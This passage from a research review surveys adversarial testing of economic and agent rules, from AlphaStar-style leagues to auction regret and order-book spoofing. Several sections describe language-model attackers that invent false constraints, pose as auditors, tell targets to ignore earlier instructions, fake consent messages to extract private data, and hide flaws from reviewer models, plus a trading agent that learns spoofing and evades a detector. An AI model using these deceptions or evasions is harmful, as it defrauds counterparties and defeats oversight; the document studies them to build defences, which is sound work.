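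They also built a less compute-intensive version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and needs no payoff table. In laser tag, it cut the loss from swapping partners to 5.5% on the small map and 15.0% on the largest. In a simplified poker game, a rival method based on fictitious play ended up less exploitable, but policy-space response oracles won more from weak fixed opponents. A tester looking for exploits in a frozen rule needs this ability to take advantage of a fixed opponent's weaknesses.

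Researchers have since produced many variants, which *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of simulated play needed. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can interpret, which would help a tester explain an exploit to the rule's designer.

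### Three uses of a population

Population-based training, in the strict sense, tunes learners by training many in parallel, replacing the worse ones with copies of the better ones, and varying the copies' settings, such as how fast they learn. The learners need not play one another. Copying can make a strong attacker stronger, but it also tends to make the population more alike, so it doesn't guarantee finding a second exploit.

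Training against a pool changes which opponents a learner faces. The pool may hold past versions of one opponent, as in a hall of fame, or several different opponents. Yuan and colleagues describe a 2020 method called RAP that trains several adversaries and draws one at random for each game. They call it population-based training, although it never replaces one learner with a copy of another.

League training adds learners whose only job is to find weaknesses. The classic example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from 2019, which *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) explains who played whom:

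| Learner | Opponents |
|---|---|
| Main agents | Themselves and all past players in the league |
| Main exploiters | The main agents |
| League exploiters | All past players in the league |

A learner periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. An exploiter that does so can then restart training from its initial network. In a league for audit rules, the rule would take the main agent's place, and exploiters that restarted after recording one loophole might find a different one.

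Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that trains a defending model against a diverse population of attacking models, so that it doesn't adapt to only one style of attack. Another, AdvEvo-MARL, trains attackers against a whole team of agents, which learn to resist them while doing their ordinary work.

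### What diverse attackers add

A larger population helps only if its members behave differently. Dong and colleagues point out that a Pareto front does not ensure this, because candidates with different trade-offs may still behave alike. ROMANCE, a method from Yuan and colleagues, trains four attackers at a time and directly rewards them for choosing different victims in the same situation. It adds a new attacker to an archive if its behaviour differs enough from that of the most similar attacker already there. The team and the attackers take turns training, with the team facing attackers from the archive.

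Yuan and colleagues compared five ways of training a team on six maps, with five random seeds each. Averaged over the maps, the teams won these percentages of their battles:

| Team trained against | No attack | Random attacks | Unseen ROMANCE attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| Random attacks | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| One adversary | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| Plain population (RAP) | 94 | 80 | 70 |
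| ROMANCE attackers | 96 | 83 | 83 |

In the first row, teams that won three-quarters of their battles under random attack won only a third against trained attackers, which shows how much random testing can miss. Training against one adversary helped teams against trained attackers, but in the other two tests they did worse than teams with no adversarial training. Yuan and colleagues blame excessive caution for the worse results in battles without attacks, and suspect that teams with many kinds of unit easily overfit to one type of attacker.

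The last column is biased towards ROMANCE, because the attackers came from extra runs of ROMANCE itself. Even against these attackers, its advantage over the plain population was statistically significant on only four of the six maps. Under random attacks, which favour neither method, the advantage was significant on one map. The evidence for using several adversaries is therefore stronger than the evidence for ROMANCE's way of making them differ.

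On one map, a team's win rate against ROMANCE attackers was 66% after training with two attackers, 69% with three and 82% with four, but five or six brought no further gain. The protection also depended on the number of attacks per battle assumed in training. A team that had trained against eight won 82% of the time against eight and 42% against fourteen.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that attacks on a single agent are limited because teammates can learn to help the victim, so its attack targets the helpers too. However, attackers that work together are harder to train. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), a study of motion planning, calls direct optimisation of an unstructured set of attackers "computationally prohibitive", and it is also difficult to tell which attacker is responsible for the result. The paper first chooses a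 coalition of attackers, then compares the outcome of their attack with the outcome when they behave normally.

*Peer Pressure*, an October 2026 study of code security, has a better control for measuring the value of a population. An attacking model writes a software patch that is useful but hides a known kind of flaw. It earns a reward only if the patch works, a real exploit succeeds against it, and the reviewing models miss the flaw. Each side has four members, each a small set of trained weights added to one shared language model.

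Two members of the same side attempt the same task against the same frozen opponents, and each is scored by the difference between its result and the other's. If one earns 0.68 and the other 0.32, they receive +0.36 and −0.36, so the difficulty of the task cancels out. Every 50 rounds, the program replaces the weakest member with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. Members that differ from their peers are more likely to survive.

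The study tested the reviewers on four applications they had not seen in training. Accuracy is the average of the share of flawed patches they caught and the share of clean ones they passed, so guessing scores 50%.

| Reviewer's training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Examples of known flaws only | 59.3 |
| Against a frozen attacker | 60.8 |
| One attacker and one reviewer together | 61.4 |
| Four separate pairs, with reviewers voting | 62.2 |
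| Two populations of four, ordinary scoring | 62.5 |
| Two populations of four, scored against peers | 64.8 |

With the same training budget, the full method beat the four separate pairs by 2.6 points, even though it used only one reviewer in the test and they used four, so the gain doesn't come from having more reviewers vote. Populations trained together with ordinary scoring beat the separate pairs by only 0.3 points. The other 2.3 points came from scoring that compares peers on identical tasks. *Peer Pressure* describes the population as a precondition for this scoring, not an independent source of gain.

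Diversity affected the range of attacks more than it affected accuracy. When the researchers stopped both replacing weak members and rewarding difference, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and the attackers' strategies covered 3.2 of the six ways of varying a disguise, down from 5.4. The narrower range is the more serious loss for a tester who wants a list of distinct exploits.

Using a population made more difference when the researchers applied the method to jailbreaks. With one attacker and one guard trained together, 8.2% of attacks succeeded. Populations with ordinary scoring reduced this to 5.9%, and populations scored against peers reduced it to 4.6%. Neither *Peer Pressure* nor the StarCraft experiments involved prices, reputations or audits, so the size of the benefit for economic rules is still unknown.

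### Compute and random seeds

These methods need widely different amounts of computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow AlphaStar's league with far less hardware. Its system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. ROMANCE ran on consumer graphics cards. In *Peer Pressure*, one run of the method in the table took about eight hours on a machine with four data-centre GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours, and twelve runs took about 384. The GPUs were busy for less than two of the eight hours, because most of the time went on building each patched application and trying to break into it. A version in which reviewers explored whole code repositories took about 120 GPU-hours per run.

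Testers of economic rules may find a similar split in cost between learning and simulation. With an auction simulator that runs in a millisecond, learning accounts for nearly all the cost, while in a market of language-model agents, most of it comes from the simulation. *Peer Pressure* saved money by storing each tested patch and training several reviewers on it. Testers could likewise reuse stored claims or bids to evolve an audit rule, as long as the attackers' next move did not depend on the rule's output.

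Results can vary between training runs, so one run is rarely enough. On one StarCraft map, teams trained against a single adversary won 80.6% of battles without attacks, with a margin of error of 27.5 points. In *Peer Pressure*, accuracy typically varied by about 1.5 points between seeds, which was enough to hide several of the differences in the table. The researchers therefore compared methods on at least twelve matching seeds.

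Some runs fail when learners settle on one strategy and stop improving. This happened in 1 of 12 runs of the full method and in 5 of 12 without the measures that kept the population diverse. At the higher rate, a tester who trained one adversary would have a 42% chance of a failed search and might wrongly conclude that the rule is sound. With three independent runs, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 7%.

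## Language-model opponents that search for profit

Reinforcement learning improves an attacker by adjusting its network's weights. If the attacker is a language model, a tester can instead keep the weights fixed and search for better instructions. The model can already bargain, bluff and deceive, so the search only has to find which of these works against a particular target.

### Searching over instructions

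The instructions given to a language model are called its prompt. Wang and colleagues adapted a method for finding jailbreak prompts, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, so that it selects for profit. The target stays frozen, and the search has five steps:

1. Start with prompts that give the attacker the rules of the game and its private information, and tell it to maximise its own payoff.
2. Write several variants of each prompt.
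3. Play each variant against the target in a number of games and average the attacker's profit.
4. Keep the variants that earned the most, discard the rest and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, take the prompt with the highest average.

Wang and colleagues kept four prompts per round, generated three variants of each and ran five rounds, so each search tried at most 60 variants. Prompt search can be much shorter than coevolution because a language model writes sensible variants, while random mutation mostly produces bad ones.

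The search uses only the attacker's earnings as feedback, and no judge reads the transcripts. By contrast, *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) evolves prompts using scores that come largely from language-model judges, and acknowledges that the judges may be biased or inconsistent. Scoring by profit avoids this problem, but it works only where a program can calculate the payoff from the outcome.

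The highest of a dozen noisy averages is usually high partly by luck, so Wang and colleagues tested each finished attacker in 20 new games. Their published algorithm also picks survivors only from the new variants, so it loses a good prompt whenever all its variants are worse. A tester can avoid this by including the old prompts in the selection.

Bargaining suits this kind of search because even a poor attacker earns something. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, had a harder task because their attackers tried to get private information out of another agent, and many prompts got nothing. They ran 30 searches in parallel and had a language model study the most successful transcripts before it revised each prompt. Whenever one search produced the best result so far, they shared its transcripts with all the others. Sharing transcripts at every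 step worked less well because the searches became too similar. An audit rule that catches most false claims would also leave most attacks with no gain, so a tester might need a similar design.

Researchers have tried other ways of improving a negotiating agent. *EvoEmo* (2025) evolves rules for which emotion the agent should express next, while *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains the model's weights on its bargaining results. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bidding for contracts review a session and rewrite their own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% and its bids contained more lies. However, GPT-4o both chose the winners and counted the lies, so the result depends heavily on one model's judgement.

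### Four games and six targets

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the attacker in four games against six target models. A game lasted at most ten turns, and on each turn a player could send a message, make a move, or both.

| Game | Set-up | When the target loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | The players divide 100, and a deal costs each of them 30 | Its share is below 30 |
| Bilateral trade | The attacker buys something worth 80 to it that costs the target 40 to supply | The price is below 40 |
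| Provision-point game | A project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player; if contributions fall short, both get their money back | It contributes more than 70 and the project goes ahead |
| First-price auction | Each player makes one secret bid for an item worth 30 to both; the higher bidder wins and pays its bid | It wins with a bid above 30 |

In ultimatum bargaining, a deal creates a total profit, or surplus, of 100 − 30 − 30 = 40. If the attacker's surplus is more than 40, the target's is negative, and the target would have done better to refuse, because both players get zero without a deal.

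The next table gives the attacker's average surplus before and after the search, with 20 games for each figure.

| Target | Ultimatum | Trade | Provision point | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 → 65.00 | 29.10 → 60.26 | 14.50 → 70.00 | 12.20 → 29.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 → 64.45 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.00 → 45.50 | 14.49 → 20.49 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 → 57.85 | 24.55 → 48.50 | 17.25 → 39.00 | 6.80 → 24.05 |
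| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 → 55.25 | 24.80 → 45.25 | 16.00 → 37.75 | 9.15 → 27.60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.40 | 19.68 → 40.50 | 19.75 → 30.00 | 4.45 → 27.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.10 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.50 → 31.30 | 7.62 → 16.80 |

Before the search, the players in ultimatum bargaining split the surplus almost equally. The search raised the attacker's surplus by between 18.85 and 44.50. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, accepting an average of 5 out of 100 and losing 25. In the provision-point game, it paid the entire cost of the project every time. In the auction, the attacker won against it while paying almost nothing, with an average surplus of 29.15 out of a possible 30.

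GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.10 in ultimatum bargaining, though it looks safer than the other targets because the attacker's average stayed just below 40. The two players' surpluses sum to 40 when they make a deal and 0 when they don't, and here the averages sum to only 26. This implies that GPT-5.2 refused a deal in about 7 of the 20 games, and that in the other 13 it lost about 20 on average while the attacker gained about 60. For each of the other five targets, the averages sum to 40, so those models accepted a deal every time.

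The paper prints a 95% confidence interval for each gain but centres it on the attacker's final surplus. For example, the interval beside the gain of 44.50 runs from 65.0 to 65.0. The separate significance tests still support an increase in all 24 comparisons, though only weakly for Qwen3-32B in the auction (p = 0.023). Neither the intervals nor the tests show how much the results would vary between searches.

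### The attackers' tactics

After the search, Wang and colleagues grouped the attackers' messages by similar wording and had a language model name the groups. In many messages, the attacker invented a constraint. It claimed that its budget had a fixed cap, that the auction software could only handle very small bids, or that the screen showed the two players' shares the wrong way round.

Others invented a procedure, with the attacker posing as an auditor or test administrator and announcing a default settlement or saying that the target had to commit its money first. Attackers also created urgency by mentioning a rival offer that was about to expire or a penalty for further haggling. In some auctions, the attacker suggested that both sides bid moderately, but then it bid more than it had implied.

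Some of the groups contained only ordinary bargaining, such as low opening offers, small concessions and an equal split. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attackers did not rely mainly on jailbreaks or prompt injection. Yet several groups contained messages telling the target to ignore its earlier instructions, which is prompt injection by the usual definition. It is hard to say how much these messages contributed without figures for what each tactic earned. A filter for such commands alone would still miss a false market price or an invented deadline.

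### Whether the fault lies in the rules or the agent

In ultimatum bargaining, either player can refuse a deal and get zero, so an agent that refuses any share below its cost of 30 cannot lose money. When the attacker raised its surplus against GPT-OSS-120B from 20.50 to 65.00, the first 19.50 of the gain could have come from hard bargaining against a competent opponent. The remaining 25 came from the target accepting a deal at a loss. With the expense rule from the first section, the fault is in the rule itself, because the company loses money even though the auditor follows it perfectly.

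Some models accept losing deals even when nobody has optimised the opponent. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. GPT-5.2 was in the strongest group, yet it apparently accepted about 13 losing deals in 20 games against the profit-seeking attacker. The games were different, so the comparison is rough, but a model that accepts no losing deals from ordinary opponents may still accept them from an attacker.

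Rules can still compensate for a weakness in the agent. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes software that inspects messages between agents before delivering them and enforces conditions such as leaving neither side worse off than with no deal. In the ultimatum game, such a check would limit the attacker's surplus to 40. But it would require information about each side's private costs, and it would still allow a deal that gave the attacker 39 and the target 1.

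In the auction, what counts as the fault depends on whose interests the tester is protecting. The target's owner would blame the agent for believing a false story, while a seller would blame the rule that lets bidders talk before they bid, since one can persuade the other to offer next to nothing. Forbidding messages would stop this but can have side effects in other settings. When Liang and Xu limited agents to numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the results for two of Google's models shifted in the seller's favour.

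Well-designed rules also do not guarantee that agents will play well. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which truthful bidding is the best strategy. One model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials, and another did so in only one, although its other bids were close to its valuation.

Bad rules can also do damage when no agent is trying to exploit them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) paid 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their prompts, to solve arithmetic problems. In one market, the agents earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. After 25 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. In a market that fined wrong answers and charged nothing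 for tokens, it rose to 94%. The agents never learned how the market paid them, so the search for profitable prompts happened through the replacement of bankrupt agents.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The increase was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting prompts may change behaviour even without selection. Wang and colleagues had no such control. Their exploits work in the simulation either way, but part of the improvement could have come from rewriting the prompts rather than from selecting profitable ones.

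Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, used language-model agents to attack a market mechanism. In their simulated market, 18 agents barter three goods, and an agent can take the other side's goods without delivering its own. They first compared eight versions of the market using scripted cheats. The best version offered mediation, in which a neutral program carries out trades for agents that choose to delegate them. They then tested that version against language-model cheats, revising the cheats' prompt five times. The most effective of the six prompts reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but the market kept working.

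Ng and Shen conclude that mediation is robust, but six versions of an attack are limited evidence for that. Only mediation faced the improved cheats, so the ranking of the eight markets is still based on tests with scripted attackers.

### Defensive rules drawn from the attacks

Wang and colleagues also used the attacks to improve the targets. They selected games in which the target lost money or, in the auction, games in which the attacker gained at least 25. The target model read the transcripts of these games and summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers added to the start of its prompt.

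In ultimatum bargaining, the six targets had been losing between 2.40 and 25.00 on average. With the new rules, they gained between 1.55 and 9.30, a large improvement but still far below the 20 or so they had earned before the search. In the auction, the attacker no longer gained 25 or more in any game.

These tests used the same attacker that had supplied the transcripts, so they show that the rules stop known tricks. Wang and colleagues mention only preliminary evidence, without figures, about attackers optimised again after the change. Most of the improved targets resisted these attackers, and a minority needed more rounds of attack and repair.

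Zhang and Yang repaired an agent that leaked private information, then searched again for attacks that worked on it. Their score runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when an agent leaks more private items sooner. It started at 3.4%, and the first search raised it to 76.0%. New defensive instructions, which required the consent of the person concerned, cut it to 2.5%. A second search then found that the attacker could fake a consent message from that person, and the score rose to 42.2%. Stricter identity checks lowered it to 7.1%, and the researchers had difficulty finding a third attack that worked better. The main results from Wang and colleagues correspond to the 2.5% stage, before a new attacker has tried the defence.

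A tester can also use prompt search to improve the defending agent. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) does this for a negotiating agent but keeps basic rules, including the ban on accepting a loss, in a part of the prompt that the search cannot change. This prevents the search from removing a safeguard to raise the average score.

### What further attempts reveal

An attacker that searches for profit can improve over many games. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much a test misses if it scores only the first attempt. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which the attacker controls part of the text a defending agent must process. In one, the defender assesses suppliers' security and the attacker writes one of the questionnaire answers. In another, the defender reviews expenses and the attacker writes the justification for a claim.

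Three models served as both attackers and defenders, and each pair played every scenario five times, for 945 contests in total. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could see the defender's earlier replies, but the defender had no memory of previous attempts. A program checked the output for a specific failure, such as a security score of at least 70 for the attacker's company. The table shows the percentage of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by each point.

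| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. The overall success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so the rates in the last row are not upper limits. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly different final figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, but the same range of 0 to 1% for the first attempt.

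Some of the increase could come from more attempts. To check this, Jain and colleagues gave two groups of attackers 15 attempts each in three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none. The sample is small, but it suggests learning from failure mattered much more than repetition.

In another experiment, attackers won 57.4% of contests against defenders that forgot each attempt and 31.5% against defenders that remembered. Attackers whose instructions were rewritten for a continuous conversation won 14.8% of contests against defenders that remembered. A platform might therefore gain some protection by linking each party's attempts, provided that the party cannot return under a new account.

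Opus won 53 of its 315 contests as an attacker, Gemini won 38, and GPT-5.4 won 17, about a third as many as Opus. Using all three attackers uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as using the best one alone, but took three times as many contests.

Jain and colleagues then tried a patch, a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 40.7% to 25.9%. It stopped every attack in two scenarios where the attacker falsely claimed authority, but made no difference in one where the defender had to protect an earlier user's password.

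Successful attacks also transferred poorly between models. Replayed attacks worked 67.2% of the time against the same model and 11.8% against the other two. An archive of old attacks is therefore a poor substitute for a new search when the agents in a market switch to a different model.

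## Auctions, trading and price setting

Testers usually can't tell how much of the possible gain a search has missed. Auctions are an exception, because a tester can calculate the best response by hand in the simplest ones, and a computer can find it exactly in some designed by neural networks. Testers can't do this for stock markets or shops, but learning programs there have found tricks that regulators already know from human traders.

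### Regret in a first-price auction

A bidder's regret is the most it could gain by misreporting its value for the item. This regret measures the auction's exploitability, where honest play means bidding truthfully.

Suppose two bidders want one item, and each one's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the rival bids truthfully, a bidder with value *v* who bids *b* wins with probability *b* and keeps *v* − *b* when it wins, so its average gain is:

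(*v* − *b*) × *b*

In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids its true value *v* earns nothing, because it pays *v* if it wins. If the rival's bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the bidder's expected gain is largest at a bid of *b* = *v*/2, where it equals *v*²/4. Averaging this gain over values drawn uniformly from the same range gives truthful bidding a regret of 1/12. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) derives the same kind of result for any distribution of rival bids. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid, truthful bidding is already the best response, so regret is zero.

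If the tester's search only tries bids within 10% of *v*, the best bid it can find is 0.9*v*, which gains 0.09*v*², or 36% of the true maximum gain. A search within 30% of *v* finds 84% of the maximum.

A bidder who could see the rival's bid would bid just above it whenever that was profitable, and would gain 1/6 on average, twice as much as a bidder who couldn't see it. Researchers who train auctions with neural networks normally use this stricter measure, called ex post regret.

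A designer who overlooks regret also overestimates the auction's revenue. If both bidders in this example were truthful, the seller would collect 2/3 on average. In equilibrium both bid half their value, so the seller collects 1/3 on average, which is half what the designer expected and the same as in a second-price auction.

The same calculation applies to people who bid through software agents. Dube considers an agent that bids whatever value its owner reports. In a first-price auction, the owner gains by reporting a lower value. Suppose the best bid is half the true value, but the platform caps the agent's bids at 40% of the reported value. The owner can still get that bid by reporting 1.25 times the true value, so the cap changes the report without changing the bid. Dube imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers, and on every model an honest owner earned less than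 one who exaggerated.

### Auctions trained against a misreporter

Roger Myerson worked out the most profitable truthful auction for a single item in 1981, for bidders whose values are independent. For two bidders and two items, nobody has found the general answer. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, turned the problem over to a pair of neural networks called RegretNet. One network decides who gets each item and the other decides what each bidder pays. Training repeats three steps:

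1. Draw a sample of bidders' values.
2. For each bidder, hold the other bids fixed and search for the most profitable misreport.
3. Adjust both networks to raise revenue and shrink the gain from misreporting, with a penalty that grows while regret persists.

RegretNet trains an auction rule against an attacker, much like coevolution, except that both sides improve by following gradients instead of by random mutation. The attacker starts with a false bid and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the bidder's profit fastest. For two bidders and three items, an older method based on linear programming took 69 hours, even with values rounded to five levels. RegretNet took just over nine hours and reached lower regret, meaning that bidders could gain less by bidding falsely.

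Later systems changed either the attacker or the auction. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) presents ALGNet as a two-player game in which a second network learns to produce the misreports, so the attacker no longer starts from scratch each time. RegretFormer, from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), rebuilds the auction around attention, the technique behind language models.

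All of these depend on the attacker in step 2. Gradient search tends to find a nearby local optimum, and a trained auction can have many. If the attacker stops at a weak one, training removes that small exploit but misses the large one, so the measured regret is low.

### What exact certification found

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) measured the gap in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*. Each unit in their networks either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged, so the whole network is a set of linear equations once every unit's on or off state is known. An integer-programming solver can therefore treat each state as a yes-or-no variable and find the best misreport with certainty. Curry and colleagues replaced the parts of RegretNet that don't fit this form with versions that do.

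Across nine comparisons, the average regret found by gradient search was between 53% and 84% of the exact average, although the two averages came from different random samples of bids. With one bidder and two items, the learned auctions also earned between 0.568 and 0.593, more than the theoretical maximum of about 0.55 for a truthful auction. This was possible only because bidders could gain by lying.

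A certificate of this kind covers only one set of values, so average regret over all possible values remains an estimate. Certificates are also slow to compute. The solver needed about five seconds per case for three bidders and two items, but 161 seconds for two bidders and three items. Adding items slows the solver more than adding bidders does, because it has to search over every item in one bidder's report.

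*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a better search for profitable lies in larger auctions. The search first tries a thousand possible values for each item, keeping the other reports truthful, to find the best lie about that item. The true regret is guaranteed to be at least the largest gain from any of these lies. The single-item lies, alone and combined, then serve as starting points for gradient search. The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder.

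| Auction | Regret with its designers' settings | Regret with the better search | Revenue, assuming truthful bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGNet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

The regret of the auction with the highest revenue was about 70 times the reported figure. RegretFormer's original test used one starting point per case, while RegretNet's used a thousand. Testing RegretFormer with ALGNet's settings, which use more starting points and smaller steps, raised its measured regret from 0.005 to 0.144. ALGNet's reported regret of 0.0016 was below the guaranteed minimum of 0.0022, so its search had missed a profitable lie about just one item.

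A stronger search need not take longer. For ALGNet with five bidders and ten items, ordinary gradient search took 217 hours to converge on a regret estimate that You and colleagues matched in 1.2 hours. Their search still gives only a lower bound on regret, so RegretFormer could be worse than it appears.

### Auctions that leave nothing to find

Another option is to design the auction so that bidders can't profit by lying. *GemNet* (2024) offers each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that doesn't depend on that bidder's own report. A bidder then gets its favourite choice by telling the truth. The hard part is ensuring that two bidders never choose the same item, which GemNet does by adjusting the menus after training.

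*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) studies auctions of a single item whose value to one bidder gives clues about its value to others. The auctions must be monotone, meaning that a winner that raises its bid still wins. If the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won, it can't lower the price by changing its bid, so it has nothing to gain from lying about the item's value to it.

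Guo and colleagues train a small network, use a solver to search for any case where a higher bid loses, and add any it finds to the training. If violations remain, a final repair raises the price offered to the winner until they are gone. In one set of tests, average revenue was within 0.26% of an upper bound that may be unreachable for any truthful auction. The best competing method, a version of RegretNet made exactly truthful in the same way, fell 2.7% short of that bound. The solver can only handle small networks, and the method covers only auctions of one item, or of several identical items when each bidder wants just one.

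Even a truthful auction can be exploited over time if the seller learns from past bids. *Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues, 2021) trains a bidder against a seller that uses earlier bids to estimate values and then redesigns the auction. In the paper's simplest case, two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and one always bids a tiny fraction of its value. The seller concludes that this bidder's values are tiny and sets its minimum price near zero. The bidder then wins only one time in four but pays almost nothing, which raises its average gain from 1/12 to 3/16.

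With two bidders and two items, a bidder using a learned strategy raised its profit by 54% without needing to know how the seller's algorithm worked. Each auction in the sequence passes a test for truthfulness on its own, but the bidder exploits the link between auctions, so a tester has to let the adversary play the whole sequence.

### Spoofing the order book

Most stock exchanges match traders through a limit order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trade takes place when someone accepts an offer, and until then whoever made it can cancel it. Many traders watch the book and raise their own bids when they see a large number of offers to buy, which they take as a sign of strong demand.

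Spoofing exploits traders who take large offers to buy as a sign of demand. A spoofer who owns shares places such offers just below the best current price, waits for others to bid the price up, sells to them, and cancels the original offers. US law bans placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, and a 2020 case ended in a $920 million settlement.

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) models a market with two kinds of trader, one that ignores the order book and one that uses it to predict prices. Spoofing can directly fool only the second kind, so a simulated market made up entirely of the first would pass a spoofing test even if its rules did nothing to prevent spoofing.

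Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, asked when spoofing is a trader's best strategy. They modelled a rising market as a small grid on which a trader moves towards a target by buying and selling two contracts. Each step carries a penalty of 1. One square is blocked because nobody is willing to trade there, but spoofing moves the block. When all actions carried the same penalty, spoofing was among the best actions in most positions, and from one of them it let the trader reach the target in two steps instead of four.

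When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of each spoof to 4.53, honest trading became the best strategy everywhere. Cutting the success rate of spoofing to one in ten did not have that effect. But the trader in the model pays the fine on every spoof, as though the regulator caught them all. The added penalty is about 3.5, so a regulator that catches one spoof in ten would have to charge about 35 to deter the same trader.

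The researchers gave the trader spoofing as a ready-made action, so it didn't discover the tactic itself. They also chose a grid on which manipulation could be profitable, and acknowledge that it might not be on others. In a separate simulation with real index prices over 92-day periods, spoofing returned 7.68% on average and honest trading 6.85%. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation of returns within each strategy, which was about six percentage points.

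### A trader that discovered spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave a Q-learning agent the individual actions that make up spoofing, but no ready-made spoofing strategy. The simulated market had 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who traded when the price strayed from their own estimate of value, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. The agent observed simple facts, such as whether it held shares and whether selling would meet its profit target. It could buy at once, place an offer slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its offers, refresh them or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request.

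Byrd also trained a detector on orders from a hand-written spoofer. The detector reads a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations and gives a score from 0 to 1. The table shows average results per simulated day. The last column is the average profit or loss of nine of the ten fast traders; Byrd reports the one nearest the exchange separately.

| Trader under test | Its profit ($) | Detector score | Each fast trader's result ($) |
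|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Learner without offers below the price or cancellation | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 |
| Learner with every action | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Learner steered by the detector | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

Nobody told the learner to spoof or rewarded it for spoofing, yet it learned to place offers it did not want filled. Profit varied widely with the size of these offers, from $23,644 a day at the smallest size to $120,997 at a medium size. The table uses the largest size.

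The ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day, of which the learner earned less than 1%. Almost all the rest went to the thousand traders who used private valuations. A tester who scored the exploit by the learner's profit would understate these losses by a factor of more than 100.

Byrd then used the detector to steer the learner away from actions that looked like spoofing. Byrd counts this as a success because the detector's score fell to 0.043 and the learner stayed profitable. But the steered learner still earned about 40 times as much as the honest traders, and the ten fast traders together lost about $768,000 a day, compared with $14,000 when the restricted learner was in the market. The steered learner may have found legitimate profits that the restricted learner couldn't reach, or a kind of manipulation that the detector had never seen. Byrd acknowledges that the detector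 can only discourage behaviour it recognises.

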